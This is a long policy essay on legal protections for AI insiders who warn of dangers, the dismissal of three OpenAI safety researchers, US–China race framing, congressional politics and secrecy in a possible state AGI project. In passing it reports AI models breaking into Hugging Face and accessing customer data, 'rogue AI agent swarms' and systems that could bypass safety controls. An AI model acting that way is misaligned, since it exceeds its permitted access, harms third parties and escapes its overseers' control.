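Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations, so they did little for the signatories of the right-to-warn letter. Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid. An engineer who says that a legal training run could produce a dangerous model may therefore have no claim if the company fires her.

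The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, would partly close this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and the House has its own version. As Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that their report was true. They could take it to a supervisor with authority over the problem, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member of Congress.

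The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe, and the government later fired her. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the board reviewing her dismissal should consider how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The board ordered her reinstatement in 2011.

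By those criteria, a report that a model broke into a network during a test would probably qualify. A prediction that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives probably wouldn't, however serious the harm, because it is too vague about how or when the harm would occur. The bill would therefore give more protection to insiders whose claims officials can check than to those who express general alarm, which sceptics of insider warnings should find fairly easy to accept.

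Under the bill, an employee who proved retaliation could get their job back, double their lost pay with interest, and compensation including legal costs. They would only have to show that the report contributed to the company's decision. But Gitau and colleagues point out that the bill doesn't mention shares, and that courts disagree about whether shares an employee hasn't yet earned count as lost pay.

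A median Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, with 44–57% of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, double pay for a year would be between $479,000 and $624,000, which is roughly the engineer's normal total pay for a year. The doubling would therefore mostly replace the equity left out of the calculation.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. Unless it does so before the session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

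Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included a whistleblower section in their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would also override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They later turned part of the draft into a separate bill on audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). If Congress replaced state protections with narrower federal ones, insiders in California could be worse off.

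### Who and what the federal bill leaves out

Gitau and colleagues wrote their analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that helps insiders raise concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. Both organizations want Congress to pass the bill, preferably with amendments.

Their most important objection is to the clause about a company's failure to respond appropriately. The employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, but the bill doesn't define an appropriate response. A company could hold one meeting about the problem and then argue that the employee had no protection. The clause has some merit, since a company that is already fixing a fault shouldn't have to defend itself before a regulator. But the bill only limits what the company can do to the employee, so removing the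 clause would do very little harm to a responsible company.

Another gap concerns outside evaluators, who may be the first to notice that an AI company has misreported its test results but aren't its employees or contractors. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They would also cover reports that a company has broken a state AI law, which matters because most AI-specific legislation in the United States comes from the states.

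Some employees would still have strong reasons to keep quiet. A foreign researcher whose visa depends on the company could lose the right to stay in the country, and the bill doesn't mention immigration. The bill would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure, but it would not ban contracts that deter people from making one. SEC rules already ban contracts that deter people from reporting securities violations.

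Proving why a company dismissed someone is difficult too. The safety executive whom OpenAI fired early in 2026 had objected to a product launch weeks before, but the timing doesn't establish the company's reason. AIWI and CARMA want courts to presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company can prove otherwise. California already has a similar presumption. The proposed rule would also help an employee who made a report because they expected to be fired for something else, but the company could rebut the presumption with records from before the report.

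The bill doesn't protect disclosures to the public. Gitau and colleagues would protect them when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They call this unprecedented in the United States, but federal employees already have something like it, as the case of Chambers, who had spoken to a newspaper, shows. Extending it to AI companies would be riskier in one respect, because an employee who wrongly judged the danger imminent might publish a technique that nobody could make secret again. Requiring employees to withhold such details would reduce the risk.

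### State and European protections

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some AI employees when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague who can investigate. The protection covers reports of a violation of SB 53 or of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also let staff report anonymously inside the company and give those who do monthly updates on the company's response.

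SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Coxon worked on pre-training, so he might not have qualified even if he had reported a specific danger to the attorney general. An employee outside the safety team can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report something they reasonably believe is illegal.

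Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees sent emails about the company's weak monitoring. Those emails show how the threshold might work. The models accessed five customer datasets, which is far less harm than the law's definition of a catastrophe requires. The employees might still have met the standard, because a court would ask what they had reason to fear when they wrote. They would have had a simpler claim if the weak monitoring broke OpenAI's published safety framework, because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to disregard its own framework.

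New York has passed a law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, but an insider there would rely mainly on the state's general labour law. Since 2022, the labour law has protected employees, former employees and some contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. This protection is broader than California's because it has no casualty threshold and isn't limited to safety staff, but it would do little for most employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who work in California.

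The European Union's AI Office opened an online tool in November 2025 that lets people with a professional connection to a model's provider anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report such breaches. It also protects those who disclose them publicly if an authority has failed to respond in time, the danger is imminent, or reporting officially would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

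The directive covers only breaches, but the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger will often be a breach. The employer's location is a bigger problem. An engineer in San Francisco can use the EU's tool, but a European court would have trouble stopping an American company from firing her.

| Law | Who has protection | A danger that breaks no law | Going public | Position in December 2026 |
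|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Covered if substantial and specific, and the company responded badly | Not covered | Bill |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle the most serious risks | Covered if catastrophic | Not covered | In force |
| New York's labour law | Current and former employees, some contractors | Covered if substantial and specific | Not covered | In force |
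| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and others with a work connection | Mostly not covered | Covered on conditions | In force for AI Act breaches |

Outside Europe, these laws protect insiders who report confidentially more than those who go public. An American insider who goes to a newspaper first may lose protection that sending the same facts to an attorney general would have given them.

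### Thirty whistleblowers

Laws can make a reporting channel safer to use without making it more effective. The best available data on what whistleblowers do come from a study by Beri and Baker, designed to help governments set up an office for AI whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. About a quarter involved fraud and a fifth safety violations.

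For each case, they spent 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields on the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the person's motives. They left a field blank when the evidence was thin, so many of their results are ranges.

Half the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act, and at least 43% had feared retaliation. Only four tried to stay anonymous, and two of them were later identified.

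Beri and Baker's figures can't show that internal reports fail while publicity works. Their external category includes both regulators and newspapers, so it doesn't separate a confidential report to an agency from a leak to the press. Their sample also contains only successful disclosures by people well known enough to be on a list.

For example, suppose 1,000 insiders report privately and 600 succeed, while 100 go public and 20 succeed. If the lists include all 20 public successes but only six of the private ones, 77% of the listed cases will be public, even though private reports succeeded three times as often.

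Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample leaves out failures and favours famous cases. They suspect that the bias towards famous cases explains why so few people in the sample sought anonymity. To compensate for the missing failures, they recorded unsuccessful attempts within each case and looked at colleagues who had stayed silent. This helps explain why people speak up, but it can't establish how often a given channel works.

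Their ten recommendations mostly concern a confidential office. It should accept anonymous tips and secure its computers so that nobody can steal informants' names. It should have enough staff to sift reports, publicize itself, show that it takes tips seriously, and advise people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation. Employers should be banned from retaliating, and insiders who receive threats of violence should get witness protection. At least four of the 30 had received death threats.

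They also want penalties high enough to deter companies, and whistleblower rewards at least as large as the SEC's, which are 10–30% of the penalty. The money could matter a great deal to someone giving up shares in an AI company. But these rewards depend on a penalty, and a company that breaks no law when it trains a dangerous model pays none. To reward warnings about lawful dangers, a government would need a separate fund, and officials would have to judge how useful each warning had been.

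### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An insider can also talk to an outside safety organisation instead of a government agency or the public. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, first reported on 1 October 2026, shows how risky that can be. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluation organisation OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

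OpenAI said the three fired safety team members had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. After they published a four-page letter on 8 October, OpenAI added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports being told of a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but OpenAI didn't disclose what the violations were or link the firings to METR.

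The researchers gave different explanations. Korbak said the company told him orally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff hadn't removed it when she asked. In their letter, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the news site *The Information*, and said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

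In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) report Balesni's claim that OpenAI said he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations." They find the timing damning because on 12 September Sam Altman had endorsed giving independent evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's president signed the White House accord on outside audits two days before the firings. Koch is not a neutral judge, since he runs AIWI and has campaigned for stronger protections.

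The accounts don't entirely contradict each other. A company can invite an evaluator in and still forbid its staff to send certain files, and Korbak could have broken such a rule while doing his job. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly which rule he broke or how. METR probably has its side of the correspondence, so an investigator could compare it with Korbak's written instructions without relying on either party's account. The disappearing messages exchanged with Ryan Greenblatt are harder to reconstruct.

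On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman about the firings. According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They gave him until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions, but had no power to compel a reply. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December.

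### Whether telling an evaluator is protected

Current American law probably would not protect an OpenAI employee for reporting concerns to METR or to Redwood Research, where Greenblatt worked. SB 53 protects reports to listed recipients, such as public authorities and the company's own managers, and neither organization qualifies. The federal bill has a similar list. It also protects people who assist "any investigation", which might help Korbak if a court counted METR's audit as an investigation. But the assistance must be connected with a protected disclosure, and ordinary cooperation with an auditor may not involve one.

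The three might have a better claim if one of them had earlier told a manager about a specific danger or a breach of SB 53. That report could be protected even if later conversations with METR were not. The employee would have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. Their public statements do not establish that any of them made such a report.

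Sending a warning to the attorney general would have been legally safer. Bonta's office served its subpoena on OpenAI the same week the firings became public, so an authority was seeking information about the company's incidents. But an employee who regards METR as part of the official investigation may not realise that the law treats warnings to METR and to the attorney general differently. If an insider has to consult a lawyer before answering an auditor's question, the auditor will learn less.

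AIWI's proposed amendment would protect METR's staff if they reported OpenAI, but it wouldn't by itself protect an OpenAI employee who confided in METR. Legislators could fix this by adding designated evaluators to the list of people who can receive protected reports, on condition that they keep trade secrets confidential. Companies might respond by inviting fewer evaluators, so the change would work better if the law also required audits.

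Even if the firings were justified, they can reduce the flow of information, because other OpenAI employees don't know which rule the three broke. Their letter describes current staff as afraid to speak. Officials should therefore be less reassured by silence from OpenAI's safety team than they would have been in September.

### Counting reports and results

Agencies could settle much of the argument about reporting channels by publishing how many reports they receive and what they do about them. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the whistleblower reports reviewed under SB 53. The summary would be most useful if it showed how long officials took to first reply, whether reports concerned violations or dangers that broke no law, and what the office did about them. The AI Office could publish the same information for its reporting tool.

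Even good counts would be hard to interpret, because insiders often go public only after a private report has failed. Suppose an agency receives 60 confidential reports and acts on 24 within three months. Of the other 36 insiders, 12 go to the press, and the agency acts on six of their reports (50%). The remaining 24 don't go public, and the agency eventually acts on nine of their reports (38%). These are the right two rates to compare, since both groups had already waited three months. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, and the insiders who went public may have had stronger evidence.

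An agency could run a fairer test by randomly selecting some reports and promising to publish a short summary of each after 60 days. If officials acted more often on those reports than on the rest, the prospect of publicity would be the likely reason. Before selecting, the agency would have to exclude any report whose summary could identify the insider or help an attacker. Because only a few companies train frontier models, this might exclude most of the important reports, so several agencies would probably have to pool their results for years.

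## The race with China and party politics

An official can fully believe a warning received through the right channel and still decide that stopping would be worse. In the United States, the usual reason is competition with China. The argument that restraint at home would give a rival the lead in AI, known as race framing, is as effective against leaked documents as against expressed concern, because the official doesn't have to dispute any of the facts. Officials who reject the argument may still lack the votes to act, depending on party politics.

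### The argument for racing

People who describe AI development as a race with China argue that China will keep training models whatever the US does, and that the US lead matters for security. Even if both are true, a US halt would increase the total danger only if losing part of that lead would do more harm than the halt prevents.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on the third premise. Suppose the US has an 80% chance of reaching a much more powerful generation of AI first, and China has a 20% chance. Whichever country gets there first has a 10% chance of losing control of its models. A six-month American pause would cut the American risk to 6%, but it would also cut the US's chance of getting there first to 60%. If China got there first and kept control of its models, that would also be harmful, though less so than a loss of control.

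The table gives the expected harm on a scale where a certain loss of control scores 100.

| Policy | If a Chinese lead is a tenth as bad as a loss of control | If it is a fifth as bad |
|---|---|---|
| US keeps racing | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| US pauses alone | 11.2 | 14.8 |
| Both countries pause | 7.9 | 9.8 |

Pausing unilaterally is slightly safer than racing in the first column and more dangerous in the second. The two policies are equally dangerous when a Chinese lead is about 13% as bad as a loss of control. Two officials who agree on everything an insider told them could therefore still disagree about the halt because they differ on how bad a Chinese lead would be.

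### What Chinese officials said about the warnings

On 14 September 2026, in a post to which Solender links, President Trump wrote that Xi Jinping had just announced that China "will be doing absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, described China's position differently the next day, when asked about the American executives who wanted to slow down. He said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly safeguards against loss of control have to improve, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026). He also said that individual countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution alone, and that Chinese authorities had just published the third version of an AI safety framework.

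China's minister of state security had also called for systems to manage AI risks to be built faster, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

These statements contradict Trump's account, but they don't refute the premise that China would keep training. None of the officials offered to stop or slow a training run, and the new framework contains recommendations.

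They were also hostile to Dario Amodei, the American who had made the most detailed proposal. In his essay on pacing AI development, Amodei had asked the US to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reported Guo's first response, on 14 September, that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the US also restricted China's access to computing power, a question that American officials who want a joint slowdown will have to answer.

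### What a lead protects against

Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", but concluded that the US should protect its own lead with chip controls and use the time this provides to be careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew the opposite conclusion in November, arguing that American companies had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

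Bessent also said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, a six-month pause might shrink the lead by much less than the example assumes. But a lead depends on more than chips. ABC News reported that some Chinese models are as capable as American ones by some measures and often cheaper to use.

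Leading in AI also doesn't protect a country from losing control of its own models. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were American. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that when his staff tried to defend themselves with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese one. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Delangue favours open models in general, and his company depends on them. Even so, the American lead did little to help Hugging Face with a problem that American models had caused.

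Framing AI development as a race with China can support government intervention if the danger involves foreigners. In June the Commerce Department cited national security when it restricted two Anthropic models. William Saunders testified in 2024 that OpenAI engineers could have stolen the company's best models. Officials who wanted to win the race had reason to act on his warning, since a thief could have passed the models to China. It is harder for them to act on an insider's warning that a model is escaping its developers' control, because the remedy may put the US lead at risk.

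### Limits that both countries could check

In the example, a joint pause is safer than either of the other policies, whichever column the official believes. But China might cheat. Suppose that undetected cheating would leave the US in the same position as pausing alone. If a Chinese lead is a fifth as bad as a loss of control, the agreement is still safer than racing unless the chance of undetected cheating exceeds about three in four. If a Chinese lead is half as bad, that threshold falls to about one in three, so an official who is more worried about China needs stronger verification.

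On 23 September, Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries start with small agreements all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then a global system of alerts. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared incident reports and said that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. His account weakens the claim that nobody in a race can slow down, though slowing down by choice is easier for a company that expects to stay ahead.

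China's commerce ministry said in September that China and the US had held their first dialogue on AI, at which the US proposed that each notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 26 September they announced a channel for handling such incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But none of these agreements limits training or lets either country inspect the other's data centres.

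### Trump's statements from September to November

Trump repeatedly described AI as a race in the autumn of 2026, but his opinions about the danger varied. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics were raising "things that won't happen", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said that "the only one that is happy about it is China". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) includes the posts. Altman had written that weekend that no amount of competitive pressure on America "should justify recklessness".

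The September statements are poor evidence that officials decline to act on warnings they believe, because a president who thinks the danger is invented doesn't need a reason to tolerate it.

Trump's November statements are better evidence. Asked on CBS whether the US should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China, he said the dangers were manageable. According to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), he didn't "mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them, but he didn't want rules that would put the US in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions.

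On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He also said, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). At the same talks Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

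By then Trump had conceded some danger and still refused strict rules, much as people who doubt early warnings would predict. But he may have meant fraud or cyberattacks by "bad elements." Nothing he said in November suggests that he had come to believe insiders such as Jacob Coxon, so nobody knows what he would do if he believed them.

His administration was willing to regulate firmly when the rules slowed China. Days before the speech, the Commerce Department had announced that data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence to supply customers there with advanced American chips.

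### Measures that drew both parties

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so AI legislation has usually needed support from both parties. The original sponsors of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, were three Republicans (Chuck Grassley, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley) and three Democrats (Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz). The Hawley–Blumenthal bill on testing advanced models also had a sponsor from each party. In September the two senators cited "recent incidents of rogue AI agent swarms" as a new argument for their existing proposal, saying the incidents had removed any doubt about the danger.

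The most lopsided vote came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a provision tying federal broadband money to a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Senators could vote to remove the provision and still oppose any limit on frontier training. Some Republicans were defending their own states' laws on children's safety or artists' rights. Ted Cruz, who had championed the freeze, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose, and in autumn 2026 he still wanted a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork of state laws".

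By contrast, all twenty signatories of the October 2026 letter to OpenAI about its dismissal of three safety researchers were House Democrats. The letter went out five days before an election, and its leader, Greg Casar, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Some Republicans also care about AI whistleblowers, as their sponsorship of S. 1792 shows. In July, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a subcommittee had written jointly to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach.

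The measures with bipartisan support protect employees, preserve state powers or let officials test models. Each gives someone more information or more freedom to act, and none would stop a training run. Legislators can therefore sponsor them without taking a position on the argument about China.

### Party differences in public opinion

Voters disagree less about AI than political speeches suggest. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 15 and 16 September. Both Democrats (80%) and Republicans (73%) put safety ahead of innovation. The margin of error for the whole sample is four points. If each party supplied about a third of the respondents, the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

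The parties differ more on how serious the danger is, and most on Trump. The table adds results from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and two articles by the polling company YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

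| Opinion | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts safety before innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Wants more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Is concerned about AI ending humanity | YouGov | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | 17 |
| Thinks AI's risks are very serious | YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Approves of Trump's handling of AI | *Trump and AI* | 4% | 40% | 36 |

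Conservatives and liberals were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, at 45% and 42%. Since then, concern has risen by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. Insiders' warnings may have persuaded liberals more, or people may have adopted the views of politicians they already supported. Polls of different people in different years can't distinguish between these explanations. Many Republicans also have no settled opinion for a politician to follow, since 42% were unsure what they thought of Trump's AI policy.

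Framing AI as a race with China doesn't seem to be a response to public demand. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Politicians can still ignore this majority with little political risk, because few people in the same poll thought either party handles AI better, and Navigator found that people rank AI below inflation and the economy.

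None of these figures measures trust in insiders. The closest evidence is Navigator's finding that people most trust independent experts outside both government and the AI industry to regulate AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly found that 86% favour independent safety standards. This preference for independence may help an outside evaluator more than an engineer who still works for an AI company, and it isn't clear how people would regard someone who has just left one.

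To test how the source of a warning and the argument about China affect opinion, pollsters could show randomly chosen groups the same warning from a current employee, a former employee or an outside tester, and add the argument about China for half of each group. To reliably detect a five-point difference among Republicans, they would need about 1,600 Republicans in each group they compared, which is more than the entire *Trump and AI* sample.

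### What the 2026 elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Their most immediate gain will be the committee chairs and the power to issue subpoenas. In 2026 House Democrats could only ask AI companies for logs and testimony, but from January a committee can compel companies to provide both. That moves Congress from inquiry to compulsory information on the ladder of intervention, and the president can't veto a subpoena.

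Insiders should gain from this, because a committee can subpoena the company records that an employee tells it to ask for. If the company refuses, the Senate can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, although the lawsuit could last longer than a training run. Criminal prosecution for contempt would depend on Trump's Justice Department.

The new majority can also shape bills. Maria Cantwell, who was in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee if Democrats won, published a framework in October under which a federal standards agency would set safety rules for frontier models. Government and outside testers would continuously test those models, and systems that could improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls would get closer oversight. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) contrasts this with the voluntary standards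 that the White House and some Republicans prefer. Cantwell had co-sponsored a Republican's bill on voluntary testing earlier in the year, so her position had hardened. The framework has no legislative text and does not settle the penalties. Continuous testing could cover models still in training, depending on how Democrats write the bill.

In the House, Ted Lieu had privately proposed forming a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won. Such a committee could give insiders an obvious place to take their warnings.

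Passing a law that Trump opposes would still be very difficult. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The Senate's 99–1 vote met that threshold, but it didn't require senators to give up anything they wanted to keep. Republicans would find it much harder to support a bill to halt training against their own president.

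A veto would leave existing state laws and lawsuits in place, and Democrats can protect those laws by declining to pass a federal bill that overrides them. Trump would also keep the powers his administration used against Anthropic in June, which don't depend on a new law.

### Votes that could settle the disagreement

People who expect officials to wait for a disaster predict that a strong AI bill will fail unless a new incident pushes legislators to pass it. The best test would be a vote in the new Congress after several months without an incident. The prediction would be wrong if legislators then passed binding limits on frontier training and cited what insiders had told them. Such a lull may be rare, since the Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and the cryptographic discoveries all became public between July and December 2026.

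A vote can also be misleading evidence of what a legislator believes. If everyone expects a veto, a legislator can support a halt to please voters without any risk of causing one, so a vote to override the veto would be more informative. A legislator who votes against a halt may have disbelieved the warning, or may have believed it but feared China more.

Congress could separate opposition based on China from opposition for other reasons by voting on a conditional limit. The bill would restrict the largest training runs only once inspectors had confirmed that China was observing the same limit. Legislators who believe the warnings and oppose a halt only because of China should be willing to support the bill if they trust the inspectors, and those who still voted no would have to give another reason.

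## Whistleblowing inside a secret state AI project

Legislators can't limit a training run they don't know about. So far, AI insiders who spoke publicly have risked their jobs, their shares or a lawsuit. If frontier training moved under government secrecy, speaking publicly about it could be a crime, and the officials who could act on the warning might be running the project.

### From classified contracts to a national project

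Leopold Aschenbrenner, who left OpenAI after warning its board about security, made the best-known case for state control in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at every mental task.

Aschenbrenner argued that private companies couldn't stop Chinese spies from stealing their models, and that a chief executive shouldn't command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also argued that somebody would have to make fast safety decisions, such as whether to delay a training run by three months when test results are ambiguous and China may be catching up. He wasn't confident that a government would decide well, but he trusted start-ups less. He had also founded an investment firm focused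 on AGI, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), so he had a financial interest in the technology.

State control could take several forms. Under a classified contract, a company would build AI for the military much as Boeing builds aircraft. Under shared control, the company would keep training models while officials owned part of it or decided who could use them. In a national project, the leading companies would merge their work, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner expected a joint venture rather than literal nationalisation, but he also expected constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave", which might mean that an insider would need permission to resign.

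Others argued for state control mainly because of espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024.

Opponents object to the concentration of power. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control, always for the same reasons. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) raises a concern more relevant to insiders, that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose malpractice. Todor Markov, for instance, left OpenAI for Anthropic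 and then accused Sam Altman of lying, but with only one project he would have had no competitor to join.

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo responds to the case for secrecy. He used to think openness would intensify the race, but now thinks rivals will race about as hard either way. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He wants companies to publish their reasons for thinking a model is safe, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally.

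### What the government kept secret in December 2026

As of December 2026, private companies still did the known training of frontier models, and there was no public evidence of a secret national project. But in May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks. The agreements cover using models, not training them. DW reported that Anthropic was not included after a dispute with the Pentagon over safety rules.

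A presidential memorandum in June went further, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It calls for high-security computing facilities for future AI systems and offers willing companies help protecting their technology. It also directs agencies to ensure that nobody can disable or modify an AI system the military depends on without prior approval. A company that found a dangerous fault in such a system might therefore need permission to switch it off. The Biden-era memorandum it replaced had a classified annex, according to the White House (2024).

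Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains the clearest classified element. It sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Companies can ask for a decision while a model is still under development. If they give officials early access, the terms must cover nondisclosure and "insider-risk". But the order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of AI development or release.

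Forlini (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would learn the details of the voluntary testing framework that followed. Unpublished details aren't necessarily classified, so an employee who disclosed them might break a contract without committing a crime.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that Trump has also been open to partial government ownership of AI companies. Partial ownership would give the government a financial reason to avoid a halt. But Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that at the end of September the administration was still relying on companies to regulate themselves.

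### What classification forbids

Ordinary classification covers only information that the US government owns, controls or has commissioned. A company's own test results normally fall outside it, so an engineer who discloses them mainly risks breaching her contract or trade-secret law. If the government commissioned the tests, it could classify the results.

To work on a classified project, an employee would need a security clearance and would have to sign a nondisclosure agreement that still applies after they leave the job. They could then discuss classified details only with people who have both a clearance and a work-related need to know them. Officials are not allowed to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but an employee who suspects they have done so has to challenge the decision through official channels.

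The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to wilfully give national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. The act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest, and judges have generally refused to let defendants argue that they had good motives. An AI researcher who revealed how a secret model was trained would be especially vulnerable to prosecution, because prosecutors could easily argue that the details would help China.

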